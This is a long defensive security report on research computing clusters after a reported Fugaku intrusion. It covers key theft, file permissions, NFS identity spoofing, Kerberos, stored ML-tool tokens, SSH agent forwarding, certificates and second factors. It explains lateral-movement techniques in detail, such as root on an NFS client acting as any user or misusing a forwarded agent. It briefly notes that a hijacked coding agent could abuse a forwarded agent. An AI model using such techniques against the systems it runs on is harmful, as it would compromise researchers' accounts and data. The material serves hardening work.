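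A second factor stops a stolen key only where the system requires it. If a centre exempts automated transfers, a stolen key for those transfers still works. Exemptions are hard to avoid where researchers' software logs in automatically, as it did at Karlsruhe in 2020. The report on Kyoto does not cover exemptions, and there is no public evidence that the intruder tried to log in there.

### Whose responsibility the keys were

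RIKEN's 2021 security white paper for Fugaku, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」 セキュリティホワイトペーパー*, divides responsibility between the centre and its users, as cloud companies do. The centre looks after the hardware, storage, system software, network and building, while users are responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials.

In November 2026 the intruder got in through systems the centre was responsible for securing and took things that users were responsible for protecting. An intruder with root could have taken a researcher's key file even if she had set its permissions so that no other user could read it. Better separation between users would not have protected the file either, but it is still worth having because it stops an intruder who holds only one ordinary account. Most of the recorded intrusions began with that level of access.

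Precautions that did not depend on Fugaku being secure would have helped. The simplest is to keep private keys off the cluster, as QMUL tells its users to do. If a job needs a key, it can use a separate one that gives access to a single destination, with few permissions there. A strong passphrase helps for a while, and a second factor at the destination helps even if the passphrase fails. A centre that only tells its users to be careful with credentials is relying on several thousand people to get this right, and the 233 keys without a passphrase suggest that this approach works poorly.

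### Rikyu and the user database

The intrusion also exposed the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyu, who may never have used Fugaku but were registered in the same authentication system as its users. Rikyu is RIKEN's machine for AI in science, with 400 compute nodes and 1,600 Nvidia GPUs, according to RIKEN (2026). It had entered full service on 14 October, less than four weeks before the intrusion began.

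RIKEN's notices name both machines in their titles, but the published details do not establish that the intruder broke into both. They concern Rikyu users' entries in the user database the machines share, and 日本時事新聞 noted that RIKEN had not said whether it stopped Rikyu itself. Sharing a user database between two machines is normal and spares staff from closing a departed user's account twice, but it also makes the database only as safe as the less protected machine.

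More data was exposed for Fugaku's 4,222 users. RIKEN's first notice listed names, email addresses and user IDs. After going through the logs again, partly with AI tools, RIKEN added postal addresses, affiliations, telephone numbers and the type of identity document each person had shown. It found no sign that the documents themselves had leaked. These details would help someone write a convincing email in RIKEN's name, and RIKEN warned users that it never asks for passwords by email. A user who fell for such an email could give an intruder access to an ordinary user account, which the intruder in this case had not needed.

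Research files in the home directories may also have been taken. RIKEN says it has found no specific evidence that research results leaked, but like similar statements from several centres in 2020, this depends on the logs. RIKEN was more cautious about the personal data and the keys. It first described them as taken or possibly taken, and from 20 November it treated them as leaked. That is the better rule for credentials, because replacing a key unnecessarily takes its owner about an hour, while a stolen key that remains trusted can let an attacker take over another centre's system.

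### Reopening Fugaku

Besides separating public services from the management network, RIKEN plans to rebuild the affected servers, redesign the network and add security measures that use AI. It is also reviewing how it divides emergency work with its maintenance contractor, and setting up an investigation committee with outside experts. Police in two prefectures have been briefed. RIKEN won't decide when to reopen until the technical measures are in place. The closure is already longer than those of ARCHER, Balena and the Swiss systems in 2020.

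Funding may have played some part. Fugaku's operating budget for the 2026 financial year is about 14 billion yen (88 million dollars), of which about 13 billion goes on electricity, utilities and other running costs, 凤凰网 reported. RIKEN acknowledged that its spending on security was small by comparison, but this shows little because the running costs are so large and RIKEN gave no figure for security. If the cause was a combination of settings, a larger budget would have helped mainly by paying for staff with time to check how the settings worked together.

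Because the intruder had reached several servers, Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, wanted to know whether the important internal systems had really been isolated from those open to the internet, and whether access controls between them were adequate. The answer to the first question is fairly clear from RIKEN's list of repairs. Yoshioka also said it is difficult to balance security against convenience, and RIKEN had been making Fugaku easier for outside researchers to use. A status dashboard, for example, lets users check whether the machine is up before they log in, and it can do this without giving the web server a way into the operations network.

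### A laboratory server in Tokyo

An intrusion disclosed earlier in the year seems to have followed the older pattern, in which attackers first compromise a machine outside the target institution. On 10 March 2026 the University of Tokyo announced unauthorised access to a research server in one of its laboratories. According to AcademicJobs' *Deciphering the University of Tokyo Research Server Intrusion*, the attackers had first compromised an outside server used by a researcher collaborating with the laboratory. There was no confirmed leak of sensitive data.

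AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and its account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence for exactly how the attackers moved from one server to the other. If the account is broadly right, the laboratory's own updates and passwords could not have prevented the first break-in, because the laboratory was not responsible for maintaining that server.

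## Closing home directories and shared storage

A home directory appears on every machine in a cluster, so a researcher can install her software once and use it everywhere. A mistake in the directory's permissions also applies everywhere, so another user who can read her files on the login node can also read them from any compute node. If someone adds a line to one of her settings files, it takes effect wherever she next logs in.

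Someone who can read a private key or token can copy it and use it on other systems, as the Fugaku intruder tried to do. Write access to certain files is often enough to act as their owner on the cluster, without stealing a credential.

### Files that act for their owner

When a user logs in, her shell (the program that reads her commands) runs a startup file such as `.bashrc`. Anyone who can change that file can make it run commands under her identity. Her list of accepted SSH keys is just as sensitive, because a key that an intruder adds to it keeps working after she changes her password, as may have happened at the San Diego Supercomputer Center in 2004.

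OpenSSH, the usual SSH server on Linux, has a default setting called `StrictModes` that makes it ignore a user's list of accepted keys if other users can write to the list or to the directories that hold it. The check does not detect an intruder who writes to the list under the owner's user ID. Shells have no comparable check for startup files.

Making a file read-only is not enough if other people can write to its directory. *Data Security Best Practices* (2023), from the US energy laboratory NREL, strongly recommends against making a home directory or a scratch directory (large temporary storage for jobs) writable by everyone. NREL offers teams a shared project space instead.

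Shared software environments are easier to overlook. A laboratory often keeps one Python installation in a project directory so that ten people can share a copy of PyTorch. If all ten can write to it, an intruder with one of their accounts can alter a package. The altered code then runs with the permissions of each colleague who imports it, and can read their keys and tokens even if their home directory is correctly closed to other users. Model files can carry the same risk, since some older formats can run code when loaded.

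The environment is safer when one maintainer owns it and the rest of the group has only read and execute permission. A member who needs another package can ask the maintainer or build a private environment from the same list of versions. This is slower than letting everyone install packages, so laboratories tend to return to group write permission unless somebody checks.

### Permissions and the umask

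Linux permissions often appear as three digits, one each for the owner, the group and everybody else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so 640 means that the owner can read and write, the group can read, and others can do nothing. Programs usually request 666 for a new ordinary file and 777 for a new directory. The kernel then removes any bits set in the umask, a setting that each program inherits from the one that started it.

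With a umask of 022, the kernel removes write permission (2) from the group and others, so 666 becomes 644. Tenable's *CIS SUSE Linux Enterprise Workstation 12 v3.1.0 L1.audit*, a configuration check, notes that the umask clears permission bits rather than being subtracted from the mode. A umask of 007 turns 666 into 660 because the kernel clears every bit for others, whereas subtracting 007 in base eight would give 657.

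| Umask | New file | New directory | Result | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 644 | 755 | Everybody can read, only the owner can write | Public software and data |
| 007 | 660 | 770 | The owner and group can read and write | A project group |
| 077 | 600 | 700 | Only the owner has access | Private work |

*umask(2)*, the Linux manual page, lists 022 as the typical default umask. With that setting, a tool that saves a token without restricting the file's permissions creates a file that every user on the machine can read, unless a directory above it is closed to them.

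The middle row of the table is safe only if the group is small. Some sites put every student in one default group, where a umask of 007 lets them change each other's files. The usual remedy is to give each user a private group with no other members. SSCC, a social science computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, combined private groups with project directories that pass their own group on to new files. Users can then keep files in their home directory private and share files in the project directory with the team without changing their umask. If colleagues need to read files but not change them, a umask of 027 gives new files mode 640 and new directories mode 750.

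A umask affects only new files, and users can change it or use `chmod` to change a file's permissions afterward. The umask also has no effect in a directory with a default access control list (ACL), which grants permissions to named users and groups, because new files there inherit the list instead. An administrator who tightens the umask across a cluster therefore has to check old files and ACLs separately.

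Restricting access to the home directory itself does more for less effort. UC Riverside's *File Permission Advice* explains that removing permissions from a parent directory protects every file beneath it. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) relies on this. According to its *Who can access my files?*, the default umask of 002 lets group members write to new files and everybody else read them, but NSC creates home directories with permissions of 700, so only the owner can reach those files. If a user later opens the directory to share one file, loose permissions on the others can expose them too. Mississippi State University's *Security Best Practices* calls for permissions of 700 on the home directory and also 600 on private keys and the shell's command history.

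Default permissions matter because few people change them. *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010) examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, where the default umask was 077. One user had given the group read and write access. The figure is old, and people may have shared files in other ways, but it suggests that nearly everyone keeps a restrictive default.

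### How NFS identifies users

Permissions protect a file only if the storage server applies them to the right person. With ordinary NFS, the client machine sends a user number and some group numbers with each request, and the Linux server uses them to decide whether to allow access, according to its manual page *exports(5)*. In the default mode, `sec=sys`, no authority signs or verifies these numbers, as Myklebust and Lever explain in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, an internet standard from 2022.

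*Real Authentication in NFS* (2006) gives the standard example. A user, Jim, sets the permissions on his data to 700. Someone with root on a client machine switches to Jim's account there, and the client then puts Jim's user ID in its requests. The server cannot distinguish these from requests Jim made himself. *The Lustre Storage Architecture* (2019), a design document for another file system common on clusters, describes this as one of the most critical security flaws of NFS.

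The `root_squash` option does not prevent it. The option is on by default, but it replaces only user number 0 (root) with the number of an unprivileged account. Every other number passes through unchanged, so the same person can still act as Jim. An administrator therefore cannot conclude from `root_squash` being on that ordinary users' files are safe from a compromised client.

Root access on a single client is enough to reach other users' files, whether an intruder gained it through a kernel flaw, a careless sudo rule or a badly configured container. Users can also get into each other's files by accident. Red Hat's *File permissions on exported file systems* warns that two people with the same user number on different clients can modify each other's files. Laboratory servers that create their own accounts often assign user number 1000 to the first account, so two such servers should not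 mount the same storage until someone has matched the numbers.

At San Diego, the intruder did not need root, because the file server accepted requests from ordinary users' programs. On a Linux server, the `secure` option rejects requests from ports that such programs can normally open. It is on by default, so an administrator should look for exports set to `insecure`.

The list of machines allowed to mount each directory also needs attention. An asterisk in it admits every client, and a network range admits any machine that obtains an address there, including a student's laptop. Naming only the machines that staff administer is safer. Myklebust and Lever's standard also lets the server require a certificate from each client, which the Linux server enforces with `xprtsec=mtls`. Encryption without client certificates leaves what they call a critical security exposure, because an unknown machine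 can still claim any user number. Even with certificates, someone with root on an approved machine can impersonate its users.

### What Kerberos adds

To prove her identity to Kerberos, a user types her password and receives a ticket, a temporary encrypted credential, which her machine uses to obtain another ticket for the file server. The server accepts requests for her files only with a valid ticket. According to Rutgers University's *Account Management*, root has no special access to home directories there under this arrangement, though it can still read everything on the local disk.

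The protection is weaker for people who are using the compromised machine. Newcastle University's *Why we can't normally give you root on shared Linux machines* (2019) explains that root can take another user's tickets wherever the system stores them, and that the file server will log root's access under the victim's name. The university's computing school therefore refuses users sudo on shared Kerberos machines.

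With Kerberos, a compromised machine exposes users with live tickets on it instead of everyone with files on the shared storage. On a desktop, that may be one person. The gain is smaller on a login node, where half the cluster's users may log in each day.

Long jobs are the main difficulty because they can outlast a user's Kerberos ticket. At TU Delft, a ticket lasts up to 10 hours and can be renewed for 7 days. If it expires during a job, the program keeps running but starts to get "Permission denied" errors, according to TU Delft's *Kerberos*. The university's cluster keeps a copy of each user's ticket with Slurm and passes it to the user's jobs. Users can also install a keytab, a file that lets them obtain new tickets without entering a password, which works until they change their password.

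A keytab is the kind of long-lived secret that tickets were meant to replace. Simon Fraser University's guide *Kerberos, Home Directories, and You* explains how to make one for jobs that run for weeks, and warns that anyone who gets it can reach all the user's files. The central store of tickets is also sensitive, since it can hold live credentials for everyone with a job in the queue.

In a reply to the question in Burian's *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI* (2025), an administrator described running a whole cluster this way. Users must log in with a password, because the login node needs it to obtain their tickets. SSH keys do not work, and editors that connect to the cluster in the background work badly or not at all. He wrote that there were "quite a few moving parts" and that it helped a lot to control the university-style central directory himself instead of having to ask another team. But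 a stolen SSH key does not open anyone's files, which he valued because his site sometimes handles personal data.

Kerberos may also slow storage, depending on the mode. Red Hat's *Performance issues on the NFS client with sec=krb\* and nconnect>1* includes one customer's test of writing a single large file over NFS 4.1. Speed was 871 MB/s with `sec=sys` and 869 MB/s with `krb5`, which only authenticates. It fell to 409 MB/s with `krb5i`, which also detects tampering, and to 349 MB/s with `krb5p`, which encrypts the data. Large sequential writes probably understate the slowdown from `krb5`. An NFS mailing-list reply in *question about the performance impact of sec=krb5* attributes the slowdown to cryptographic work on every request, so a training job that opens millions of small images could slow down more.

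According to the same reply, a client with its own Kerberos key may use it to set up the connection but still send plain user numbers for file access, which makes the configuration look safer than it is. Administrators should therefore check the `sec=` setting on each export. If it includes `sys`, the server still accepts unverified user numbers.

### Machines that users administer

Simon Fraser University uses NFS both with and without Kerberos. Professors and laboratory administrators often have sudo on their workstations, so these machines must use Kerberos. The cluster's nodes mount home directories without it because they are in a locked room, only IT staff have root on them, and jobs can run for months.

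This division of effort is reasonable, but on the cluster it works only if no intruder ever gains root on a node, and intruders did gain root in most of the large cases since 2004. A site that stores health records or unreleased model weights has more reason to use Kerberos on the cluster too, despite the trouble, or to keep that data on separate storage that fewer machines can mount.

A laboratory server on which students have root should not mount shared home directories over plain NFS. Leaving out the mount is easy for the administrator, but users must then copy data back and forth under their own logins, which takes time and leaves old copies on a machine that may have no backups. Newcastle takes a similar approach with a special-purpose machine that has ordinary logins but no access to the university's network drives, and users must not store their campus credentials on it.

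As a compromise for a machine with one user, the server can export only that person's directory to it and use the options `all_squash` and `anonuid` to treat every request as coming from that person. Macklem and Lever (2026), in *Remote Procedure Call Identity Squashing via x.509 Certificate Fields*, propose a more secure version in which the client's certificate names the user. They point out that Kerberos is poorly suited to long-running services because its tickets expire within hours. Their proposal is still a draft, and the certificate restricts access only if the server enforces it.

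| Arrangement | Files that root on the client can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NFS | Those of every user on the exported storage | Staff must control every client |
| Plain NFS with client certificates | The same, but only from approved machines | Issuing and renewing certificates |
| Kerberos NFS | Those of users with live tickets on that machine | Expiring tickets, password logins, some loss of speed |
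| One user per client | That user's | A separate export or certificate for each person |
| No mount | None, unless the machine holds other credentials | Copying data by hand |

### Lincoln Laboratory's file controls

Even with good defaults, users can open their files to everybody. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prevented this by making root the owner of each home directory, so users cannot change the directory's top-level permissions. The directory's group is the user's private group, so nobody else can enter. To share anything, users have to go through the project groups and data stewards that Prout and colleagues describe.

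Every Linux machine has directories where all users can write, and closing home directories does not protect the files in them. Programs leave temporary files in `/tmp` and share memory through files in `/dev/shm`. The laboratory therefore modified the Linux kernel to enforce a security mask, or smask. It works like a umask of 007 that users cannot change, and it applies to `chmod` as well as to new files. A user who tries to set a file to 644 gets 640. The modified kernel also stops users from granting access to groups they do not belong to, and limits ACLs in the same way.

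Support staff sometimes need to publish a dataset, an AI model or a compiler for everyone. The `smask_relax` tool lets approved staff open a session with a looser mask of 002, set the permissions and exit. This is safer than giving them root, but a mistake in that session can still expose a file to the whole cluster.

The design slows sharing. MIT SuperCloud's *Shared Groups*, a user guide for a related system at MIT, asks anyone who wants a group to email the staff its name, owner, members and any data restrictions. If the owner is a student, a faculty adviser must act as backup. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users find this bureaucratic, but consider it a chance to teach them the rules for handling data.

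Sharing also fails in ordinary ways. Files dragged into the group directory with a graphical program can end up with the wrong permissions, and files can keep their creator's private group, so colleagues cannot open them. Scripts that refer to a path in their author's home directory fail for everybody else. MIT SuperCloud explains how to fix these problems with `chmod` and `chgrp`, which changes a file's group, and staff repair the rest. A site that adopts the design can expect such requests, particularly each autumn.

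Even with these controls, users can see the names of other people's files in `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`, so file names should not contain anything confidential. Slurm can give each job its own `/tmp` and `/dev/shm` on compute nodes, as HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends, but login nodes need another solution. The controls also do little inside a project group, where members who can all write to a shared environment can still alter each other's code. The group needs its own rules about who maintains that environment.

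Maintaining a modified kernel is probably the largest burden for other sites. Somebody has to test the changes against each kernel update, and a delay would leave known flaws unpatched, which intruders have exploited before. The laboratory has published its code, but a university department with two administrators may not want to maintain it.

Such a department could copy the approach of NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois, which needs no kernel changes. NCSA's *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)* describes a setup in which root owns the home directories and an ACL gives each user access to their own. The centre also changed the default umask from 022 to 077. Users can still loosen permissions on files inside, but nobody else can reach those files until staff open the top directory. To share outside a project, a user files a request, and staff either grant access to specific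 people or let everyone pass through the top directory. Before letting everyone through, staff check whether the user's umask would expose other files. This approach leaves `/tmp` less protected than at Lincoln Laboratory but removes the most common mistake.

For a laboratory without such controls, ACLs are still better than opening a directory to everyone. Caltech's *Sharing Files and Access Control (ACLs)* recommends granting a collaborators' group read access instead of using `chmod 777`, which exposes the data to every account on the cluster.

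### Tokens that machine-learning tools store

A researcher who trains models may have half a dozen tokens in her home directory, because the login commands of common tools automatically save them there so that she won't have to log in again. The usual locations are below, though they can vary with the tool's version and settings. `~` stands for the home directory.

| Tool | Usual location of the stored credential |
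|---|---|
| Hugging Face (models and datasets) | `~/.cache/huggingface/token` |
| Weights & Biases (experiment tracking) | `~/.netrc` |
| Amazon Web Services | `~/.aws/credentials` |
| Google Cloud | `~/.config/gcloud/` |
| Microsoft Azure | `~/.azure/` |
| Kaggle (datasets and competitions) | `~/.kaggle/kaggle.json` |
| Docker (container images) | `~/.docker/config.json` |
| Git, with its plain-text store | `~/.git-credentials` |

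Tokens also end up in notebooks, job scripts, `.env` files and shell history. Permissions of 600 protect these files from other ordinary users, but not from root or a malicious package running as the owner.

Laboratories often want one shared copy of each model downloaded from Hugging Face, and some set the variable `HF_HOME` to a common directory to get it. By default, Hugging Face's tools also store the login token under `HF_HOME`, so the whole group may be able to read one person's token. Setting `HF_HUB_CACHE` instead moves the downloaded models and leaves the token in the user's home directory.

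Often the best alternative to storing a token is to set up the job so that it doesn't need one. A researcher can download a model before the job starts, or staff can keep popular models in a directory that users can read but not change. Researchers can also use Weights & Biases to record an experiment offline, then upload it later from another machine.

If a job needs an access token, it should have its own, with an expiry date and only the permissions it uses, such as read access to one private model. Someone who steals that token then cannot alter the laboratory's models or delete its storage. Using a different token on each cluster also lets the owner revoke an exposed one without disrupting her work elsewhere.

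For cloud storage, a user can sign in through her institution and receive credentials that last for hours. A larger site can go further and let each job authenticate to the cloud provider, which issues temporary credentials for that job alone. This leaves no permanent cloud key in anyone's home directory. However, the site has to run an identity service that the provider accepts, and long jobs need automatic renewal, as they do with Kerberos.

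Cloud providers can attach a role to a whole rented GPU server, and programs on it then fetch temporary credentials from a local address. This works well with one user, but on a shared server any user's program can normally fetch the same credentials. A role that can read every project's storage therefore gives every user that access. The administrator should either block users from reaching that address or limit the role to data that all of them may see.

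## Limiting what SSH keys and forwarded agents can reach

Agent forwarding can let an intruder on a cluster use a researcher's private key to log in to other machines, even if she keeps the key on her laptop, as centres advise. The intruder cannot copy the key but can get her laptop to sign login requests.

### How a key login works

When the researcher connects, the login node proves its identity with a host key, a key pair that belongs to the machine. Her SSH program compares the public half with the copy it saved on an earlier visit. On a first visit it has no copy, so she should compare the key's fingerprint (a short code computed from the key) with the one the centre publishes.

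The two machines then set up encryption and compute a session identifier for that connection. Her SSH program offers a public key. If the server finds it in her list of accepted keys, the program signs a message containing the session identifier and her username, and the server checks the signature. Nobody can reuse the signature on another connection, because its session identifier would be different. The private key stays on the laptop, so an altered SSH program on the cluster, like those in the Kobalos intrusions, cannot record it the way it could record a password.

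An SSH key stays valid until an administrator revokes it, and colleagues can share one (Gudu, Hardt et al., *Enabling Secure Shell Access with OpenID Connect*, 2025). Old keys also pile up. The mathematics department at the University of Cambridge asks users in its guide whether some of the keys on their lists were temporary copies from another cluster that they have since forgotten.

### What a forwarded agent gives an intruder

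Suppose the researcher is on a login node and wants to download code from a private repository that accepts the key on her laptop. If she connected with agent forwarding on, the login node has a socket (a special file through which programs exchange data) that connects to the SSH agent on her laptop. Git sends its login request through the socket, the agent signs it, and she gets access to the repository without having to put a private key on the cluster.

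File permissions stop other ordinary users from opening the socket, but they don't stop root or a process running as her, such as a tampered Python package or a hijacked coding agent. In the design note *SSH agent restriction*, OpenSSH developer Miller (2022) calls SSH agents a frequent target and explains that whoever controls the remote machine has full use of the keys in a forwarded agent. That includes keys she loaded for other sites.

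The intruder can request signatures until her SSH connection closes, the keys expire, or she removes them from the agent. Many people leave connections open all day. Closing a connection does not end logins the intruder has already made through it, and the intruder may have added a permanent key to her list of accepted keys on each new machine.

An intruder who misuses a researcher's forwarded agent leaves few traces. The destination server records a login with her key from the cluster's address, but legitimate forwarding produces the same record. The agent on her laptop normally keeps no log of its signatures. The cluster may record the outgoing connection, but an intruder with root can alter records stored there, so administrators should keep a copy on another machine. Asking the researcher whether she made the login also helps.

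Centres disagree about agent forwarding. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* recommends an SSH configuration that turns it on for the centre's login and transfer machines, and suggests using it to reach code-hosting sites. Forwarding gives users less reason to store private keys in their home directories. But this configuration forwards the whole agent, so an intruder with root on one NERSC machine could use any key in it, including one that opens another institution's cluster. Miller advises users to avoid forwarding where they can.

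A centre can refuse to forward agents by setting `AllowAgentForwarding no` on its SSH servers. This prevents accidental forwarding, but an intruder with root can change the setting back, so the reliable place to turn forwarding off is the user's own computer.

### Safer ways to use keys

Many people forward an agent only to reach machines behind a gateway, or jump host. SSH's ProxyJump option lets them do this without agent forwarding. The jump host relays encrypted traffic between the user's laptop and the final machine, and the laptop carries out the key login with that machine directly. The jump host can't read the traffic or request signatures from the user's agent. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) requires users to go through a jump host to reach Slurm nodes, even from inside the laboratory's network.

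ProxyJump does not help when a program on the remote machine needs to log in somewhere else. Readers of *Restricting SSH agent keys* (Edge, 2022) gave the examples of copying files between two remote machines and using Git on one of them.

For these cases, OpenSSH 8.9 and later can restrict where a key works. A user might load her key like this:

`ssh-add -h login.hpc.example -h "login.hpc.example>git.example" ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`

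The agent will now use the key to log in from the laptop to the cluster, and through the cluster to the Git server, but nowhere else. Each SSH client along the way sends the agent the host key of the server it is connecting to, with that server's signature as proof. The login request also includes the destination's host key, and the agent checks all of this before signing.

An intruder on the cluster can still use the key to log in to the Git server, and can even pass the agent connection to a third machine and log in from there, though only to the same server. The restriction is off by default, according to OpenBSD's *ssh-add.1* manual page (2022). The laptop must also have the host key of every listed machine on file when the user loads her key. The setup takes some care to maintain, so it is better suited to a few people who need forwarding than to several thousand users.

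The agent can also ask the user to confirm each signature. Miller considers this fairly easy to defeat, because an intruder who knows when the user usually connects can send a request at that moment. In 2022 the confirmation pop-up did not show which machine the request was for.

A hardware-backed key has a similar weakness. The private key never leaves the device, so malware on the laptop can't copy it. But if the device signs without a touch, a forwarded agent is as useful to an intruder as it would be with an ordinary key. If the device requires a touch, the intruder can wait until the user is about to log in somewhere and send a request first, as Miller explained in a comment on Edge's article. Still, some users can get hardware keys at no extra cost. *Enhanced SSH Security* (2025), from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how users can log in with smart cards they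 already have from officially recognised issuers.

Using a separate key for each site limits what a thief can reach with one stolen key file, and lets the owner revoke that key without losing access elsewhere. Separate keys do not protect the owner if she loads them all into one agent and forwards it.

| Remedy | Workflow it breaks | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| ProxyJump without forwarding | Git over SSH on the cluster; direct copying between two clusters | A token for one repository; a data-transfer service, or copying through the laptop |
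| Confirmation for each use | Unattended scripts; tools that open dozens of connections | A separate, limited key for the script |
| Destination restrictions | Onward logins where either end runs OpenSSH older than 8.9; signing Git commits | A second key for signing |
| Hardware-backed key with touch | Unattended scripts; computers with disabled USB ports | A separate, limited key for the script |
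| One key per site | Logins, because the server may give up after the agent has offered six wrong keys | An SSH configuration that names the key for each site |

### Moving between machines inside a cluster

Some programs that run across several compute nodes use SSH to start their processes on the other nodes. In June 2020, a month after the European intrusions, Arasan (2020) asked on the Slurm mailing list, in *ssh-keys on compute nodes?*, whether users' keys therefore had to be on every node. Jeffrey Frey of the University of Delaware replied that well-integrated MPI libraries start their processes through Slurm and don't need SSH, but that some older and commercial programs do, so his site created a key pair in each user's home directory for use inside the cluster.

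Michael Jennings of Los Alamos National Laboratory preferred host-based authentication. With this method, a compute node checks the host key of the machine a login comes from, then trusts that machine to identify the user. Administrators set this up for the whole cluster, so they don't have to create and maintain a passphrase-less key pair for each user.

Bisbal (2020), of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, warned in *ssh-keys on compute nodes?* that an intruder who takes over an account on one machine can then use it on every machine in the trusted group. Bisbal argued that requiring users to unlock their keys with a passphrase keeps the damage to one system.

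Bisbal's objection matters little on a cluster like Delaware's, where home directories are on shared storage. Every node has the same private key and list of accepted keys, so an intruder with one user's account can already log in to all of them. The key pair is a greater risk than host-based authentication, which needs no user key. An intruder can copy the private key and, if the login node accepts it, return from outside after the user has changed her password.

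A passphrase helps less than Bisbal suggests. An intruder who can't unlock a user's key can still add a new one to the list of accepted keys, which every node reads. To contain the damage, the site would have to keep that list where users can't edit it. Even then, an intruder with a user's account can submit jobs to the compute nodes using the account's normal permissions.

Jennings's case is weaker against an intruder with root on a trusted machine, who can log in to the others as any ordinary user. With plain NFS this adds little, because root on one node can already reach every user's files. It matters more with Kerberos, because the intruder could get around much of its protection by logging in as other users on the nodes where they have live tickets.

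Jennings replied to Bisbal that one compromised node is not significantly different from a compromised cluster, apart from the administrators' host. That is true of many clusters, but administrators can limit the damage by making trust one-way. Mark Hahn, who said ComputeCanada had used host-based authentication widely since about 2003, suggested that compute nodes should trust login nodes and one another, login nodes should not trust compute nodes, and administrators' machines should trust no other machines. Ole Holm Nielsen of the Technical University of Denmark also recommended leaving Slurm's own servers out of this arrangement, since ordinary users have no reason to log in to them.

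Hahn's suggestion that login nodes of equivalent clusters might trust each other is riskier, since an intruder with root on one could then enter the other. Within one cluster that uses plain NFS, though, one-way host-based trust is better than giving every user a key without a passphrase. If all parallel programs start through Slurm, users hardly need SSH between nodes except to check on running jobs, and Slurm can limit their access to the nodes where those jobs are running.

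### Certificates that expire

An SSH certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key may be used to log in under certain usernames until a certain time. Because the servers trust the authority, they don't need a list of each user's keys. The user still needs her private key to log in.

*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs. A program on the researcher's laptop sends her public key and opens a web page where she signs in, usually with her university account. The system checks that she belongs to an active project, and the certificate authority returns a time-limited certificate. The program can also configure ProxyJump for her.

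On Isambard-AI, a researcher has a separate Linux account for each project, so an intruder who takes over one account does not automatically get her files in the others. If she leaves her university and loses her university account, she can't get another SSH certificate. With ordinary SSH keys, someone would have to remember to remove hers.

SSH certificates last 24 hours by default at NERSC and, according to CSC's *Setting up SSH keys*, on the Finnish supercomputer Roihu. A thief who copies a user's private key and certificate can therefore use them for a day at most. A passphrase on the key might prevent even that, but NERSC issued unencrypted private keys with its certificates, according to slides from NERSC (2019).

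Expiry does little if servers also accept permanent keys from home directories, because an intruder can add one within minutes of getting into an account. CSC accepts public keys only through its web portal. Login servers at Radboud University in the Netherlands now ignore keys listed in home directories, and users send their public keys to staff instead, according to *lilo access via ssh pubkey and ip range* (2025), a notice from C&CZ, the science faculty's IT department. For convenience, the staff imported keys that users had added or changed since 9 December 2024. A site that does the same should ask the owners to confirm each key, since an intruder may have added one of them.

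The authority becomes a valuable target, because anyone with its signing key could issue certificates in any user's name. WAYF, Denmark's login federation for research and education, helped develop a certificate service for a platform that gives access to supercomputers across Europe, scheduled to launch in April 2026. The service keeps its signing keys in a hardware security module, which is designed to use keys without releasing them.

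A smaller site might not want to run a certificate authority. *SSH logins in practice*, a 2026 FOSDEM talk, compared certificates with OpenPubkey SSH for a cluster of dozens of machines. OpenPubkey SSH also provides short-lived logins and works with existing identity providers, but it does not help users verify that they have reached the right server.

Daily renewal causes some support work. When a NERSC certificate expires, the user gets no notice from the server or her SSH program. The server instead prompts for her password and a one-time code, and a script that logs in automatically will stop at that prompt. CSC's troubleshooting page, *ssh keys not working*, tells users who cannot log in to check whether the certificate is still valid and whether their SSH program is using the matching private key.

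### Multi-factor authentication

A second factor stops a thief who has only a password or only a private key, but the server must require it for both kinds of login, and some centres do not. TU Darmstadt made a second factor mandatory for password logins in December 2025, but according to its *2FA at Lichtenberg HPC* (2025), key logins are not affected. A stolen key without a passphrase, like more than half of those taken from Fugaku, would still work there. Users of the University of Cambridge's research cluster must enter a one-time code with either a password or a key, according to the university's *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)*. TACC, the supercomputing centre in Texas, has the same rule.

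Attackers still get in with passwords alone. In a talk to research computing staff, Sumailov (2024) described a campaign against research and education that came to light in 2023. The attackers had been active for three years and compromised more than 200 servers at over 25 organisations by guessing passwords or reusing passwords from other accounts. A second factor would probably have stopped most of those logins.

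The largest recent rollout of two-factor authentication with published numbers is at CERN. It enrolled its staff in 2023, then about 12,700 accounts of visiting researchers in 2024. According to CERN's *Computer Security* column, about 7,300 accounts of people who work with CERN but never go there were to follow in 2025, and by then 32,000 people were using a second factor.

Those enrolments were for CERN's web login. CERN later began requiring the second factor for SSH connections from the internet to LXPLUS, its shared Linux service, starting with a tenth of the test machines on 2 September 2025. It kept an older service available as a fallback until 10 October.

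CERN later reported that the change went generally smoothly, but did not say how many logins failed or how many users asked for help. The main problem was dropped connections. If a user's Wi-Fi fails or her laptop goes to sleep, she loses the session and has to enter another code. The security staff had expected this, but more than 600 people who manage CERN's data-centre services already logged in this way. As a remedy, CERN planned a VPN (an encrypted connection to its internal network) that would stay connected for longer.

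Some users try to automate the second factor, which can remove most of its benefit. In March 2026, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory offered colleagues a tool that generated CERN's one-time codes on their own computers. Four days later, *A tool of Automated SSH/SCP access to CERN lxplus* (Ye, 2026) announced that the tool was no longer available, because CERN's security team required the second factor to be physically separate from the operating system.

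If one laptop stores both the password and the secret that generates the codes, malware there can steal both. CERN therefore bans password managers as a second factor. NERSC allows them but encourages users to install them on a machine other than the one they log in from. A small hardware key that requires a touch is safer than a password manager on either machine, even if the key stays in the laptop, because malware cannot press the button.

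Not everyone can use a phone or hardware key at work. One CERN user works at an institute that bans smartphones and disables USB ports, so he calls his partner on a landline to get the code.

#### Exemptions for automated transfers

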